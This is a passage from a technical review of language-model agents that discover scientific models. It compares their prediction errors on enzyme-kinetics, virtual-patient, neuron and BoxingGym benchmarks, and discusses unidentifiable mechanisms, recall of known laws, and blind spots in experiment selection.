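| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 74.9% | 15.8% |
| 25 | 78.4% | 15.8% |

Murphy put nine standard rate laws into MDA's initial pool, and these are the true laws for nine of the 57 reactions. The other 48 combine several mechanisms, so they are the better test of discovery. On those, after 15 measurements, MDA's pass rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a version limited to the nine standard laws (95% interval 28 to 51), so the language model's proposals mattered. Choosing experiments instead of running random ones also helped, cutting prediction error to about a third on a subset of 12 reactions (ratio 0.31, interval 0.13 to 0.70).

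Three examples after 15 measurements show what a pass means:

| Reaction | MDA's formula | Error | LLM-AutoSciLab's formula | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michaelis–Menten | correct form | 0.002 | correct form | 0.011 |
| The same with an inhibitor and a temperature effect | correct form times three unnecessary factors | 0.033 | product of powers | 0.750 |
| Fractal kinetics | curve that levels off | 0.115 | product of powers | 0.018 |

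In fractal kinetics the rate is kECᵅ, where E is the amount of enzyme and C the substrate concentration, so the rate keeps rising as substrate is added. MDA chose kECⁿ/(Kⁿ + Cⁿ), which levels off, and its error was more than twice the limit. LLM-AutoSciLab passed with a product of powers of all seven conditions, the kind of formula that had failed badly on the previous reaction. Its formula wrongly includes temperature to the power 0.275, but that factor changes by less than 4% between 290 and 330 kelvin, so it hardly affects the predictions.

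A wrong formula can therefore pass if its predictions are close enough. The limit is loose for slow reactions. At a rate of 0.1, an error of 0.05 in log(1 + rate) means the predicted rate is off by about half. Murphy also found that the benchmark's paper mentions a limit of 0.01, while its code uses 0.05. Only one of the six formulas in the table would pass the stricter limit.

### Virtual patients and mystery neurons

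GlucoseBench has 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. For each patient, the agent sees two six-hour recordings, chooses meals and insulin doses from a menu for four more, and then predicts the patient's response to 12 new combinations. Murphy reports that MDA predicted glucose much better than two standard time-series methods and a language model working directly from the data. For insulin, which is easier to predict, MDA only tied with the time-series methods.

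For one patient, a single model had 99.81% of the weight after six recordings. That model can't have been the true one, because the simulator has 13 hidden variables and MDA's models can have at most six. Its weight was high only relative to the other models in the pool.

NeuronBench has six simulated neurons, each with the standard currents and one hidden extra mechanism. After ten recordings, the agent predicts features such as spike counts for 24 new stimuli. Real ion channels open and close at random. Over the whole run, models that included this randomness had between a fifth and a third of the error of deterministic models, depending on how Murphy fitted them.

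The noise assumption can also change which mechanism seems right. In a separate test with two candidate mechanisms and known parameters, the deterministic likelihood favoured the wrong mechanism when channel noise was strong, while a likelihood that included the randomness favoured the right one at every noise level.

### Newer results on BoxingGym

Murphy also ran seven of the BoxingGym environments with Claude Opus 4.7. One comparison was with a reimplementation of Box's Apprentice, the benchmark's own agent, which has a language model write one statistical model and choose the next experiment. On five regression problems, MDA matched or beat the Apprentice, and on all five it beat a language model that predicted directly from MDA's data. The Apprentice did worse than direct prediction on two of them, so adding one explicit statistical model still didn't reliably help, even with a newer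 language model. MDA differs from the Apprentice in several ways, including how it chooses experiments, and these results don't show which difference matters.

Results in the other two environments were less encouraging. In the exam problem, with six students and six questions, both agents' predicted probabilities had a mean squared error of about 0.27. Always predicting the overall success rate of two-thirds would give a lower error of 0.22. In the search for hidden signal sources, the experiments MDA chose were no better than random ones. A version that also tried to reduce uncertainty about the parameters did worse than random because it kept measuring next to one suspected source.

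Yuh and colleagues use a similar loop but estimate the information gain more directly, covering both the model's form and its parameters. They also set the priors by fixed rules, whereas in MDA the language model can choose parameter ranges after seeing the data, which can inflate a model's evidence. With Claude Opus 5.5, their system had the lowest final prediction error on all four benchmarks they tried, including ChemBench and BoxingGym, and it recovered the exact formula more often than the other agents. Aiming for information about both form and parameters worked better than aiming for either alone. They didn't test MDA, so it is unclear which system is better.

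### Different mechanisms, same predictions

Some questions have no answer within the available experiments. Suppose a drug in a pill enters the blood at rate a and leaves it at rate b. After a dose D, its concentration at time t is

c(t) = (D/V) × a/(a − b) × (e^(−bt) − e^(−at))

where V is the volume that the drug spreads through. Take a = 2 and b = 0.5 per hour, with V = 20 litres. Now swap the rates, so that a = 0.5 and b = 2, and set V to 5 litres. The curve is exactly the same for every dose and every time.

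In the first case the body absorbs the drug quickly and clears it slowly, and in the second it does the opposite. Experimenters can't tell the two apart by giving more pills. Both versions pass the same posterior predictive checks, and their disagreement V(x) is zero for every pill. An injection into a vein would distinguish them, because the concentration would halve every 1.4 hours in the first case and every 21 minutes in the second.

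What an agent can learn therefore depends on which experiments it may run. NeuronBench includes drugs that block particular ion channels, which would test a proposed mechanism directly, but Murphy let the agents choose only among 90 patterns of electrical current. Murphy scores predictions rather than mechanisms because different hidden mechanisms can respond similarly to interventions. For the same reason, a proposed variable with a name like "sensor lag" may predict well without matching anything in the body.

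### Laws the language model may already know

These benchmarks draw mostly on known laws. ChemBench combines standard enzyme mechanisms, and BoxingGym reuses the dugong and falcon examples. Murphy describes five of the six neurons as nonstandard, but three of those have mechanisms with established names: the h-current, T-type calcium and D-type potassium. An agent could therefore do well by recognising the problem instead of working out the model from the data.

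Some benchmarks change the laws of physics. NewtonBench, as Murphy describes it, has 324 tasks with systematically altered laws, and *Gravity-Bench-v1* includes cases in which gravity departs from the real law. Other work limits the context given to the model. *PhysGym* (2025) varies how much the agent is told about the physical setting and the variables, and Yuh and colleagues hid variable names and task descriptions on three of their four benchmarks. Their results on those three are harder to explain by recall, although a language model might still recognise a familiar curve from the numbers.

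Altered laws can follow patterns of their own. The prompt for LLM-AutoSciLab, which Murphy reprints, states that difficult laws sometimes have Euler's number e as an exponent and instructs the language model to try e whenever a fit gives about 2.72. This advice suits a set of invented puzzles, but there is no reason to expect it to help with real data.

### Blind spots in the critic and the pool

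A critic can test only for problems that it thinks of. One of CriticAL's radon statistics, as in the earlier example, compares the spread of measurements with floor code 0 to the spread of those with floor code 1. On the radon data that AgentBayes examined, this statistic would leave out the rows with the unusual floor code 9. The language model that wrote it shared the assumption that floors are numbered normally, and a second language model with similar training might well do the same.

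Choosing experiments by disagreement can also miss a variable that every model in the pool ignores. If none includes acidity, for example, they all predict that changing it will have no effect. V(x) then doesn't depend on acidity, so the agent has no reason to vary it, even if it matters. More data from the chosen experiments won't necessarily reveal the gap, and Yuh and colleagues point out that data alone can't add a missing form to the pool. An occasional random experiment would help, because its choice doesn't depend on the models' shared assumptions.

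Testing a model's predictions on new people or new samples is another safeguard. Murphy describes AutoCog, a 2026 system in which language-model agents propose theories of human decision-making, choose experiments that distinguish between them, and test the theories on online participants. It found a new rule for how people combine cues, in which each further increase in a cue counts for less. The rule then held up in a preregistered experiment with new participants, where the researchers had fixed the prediction and the analysis before collecting the data.
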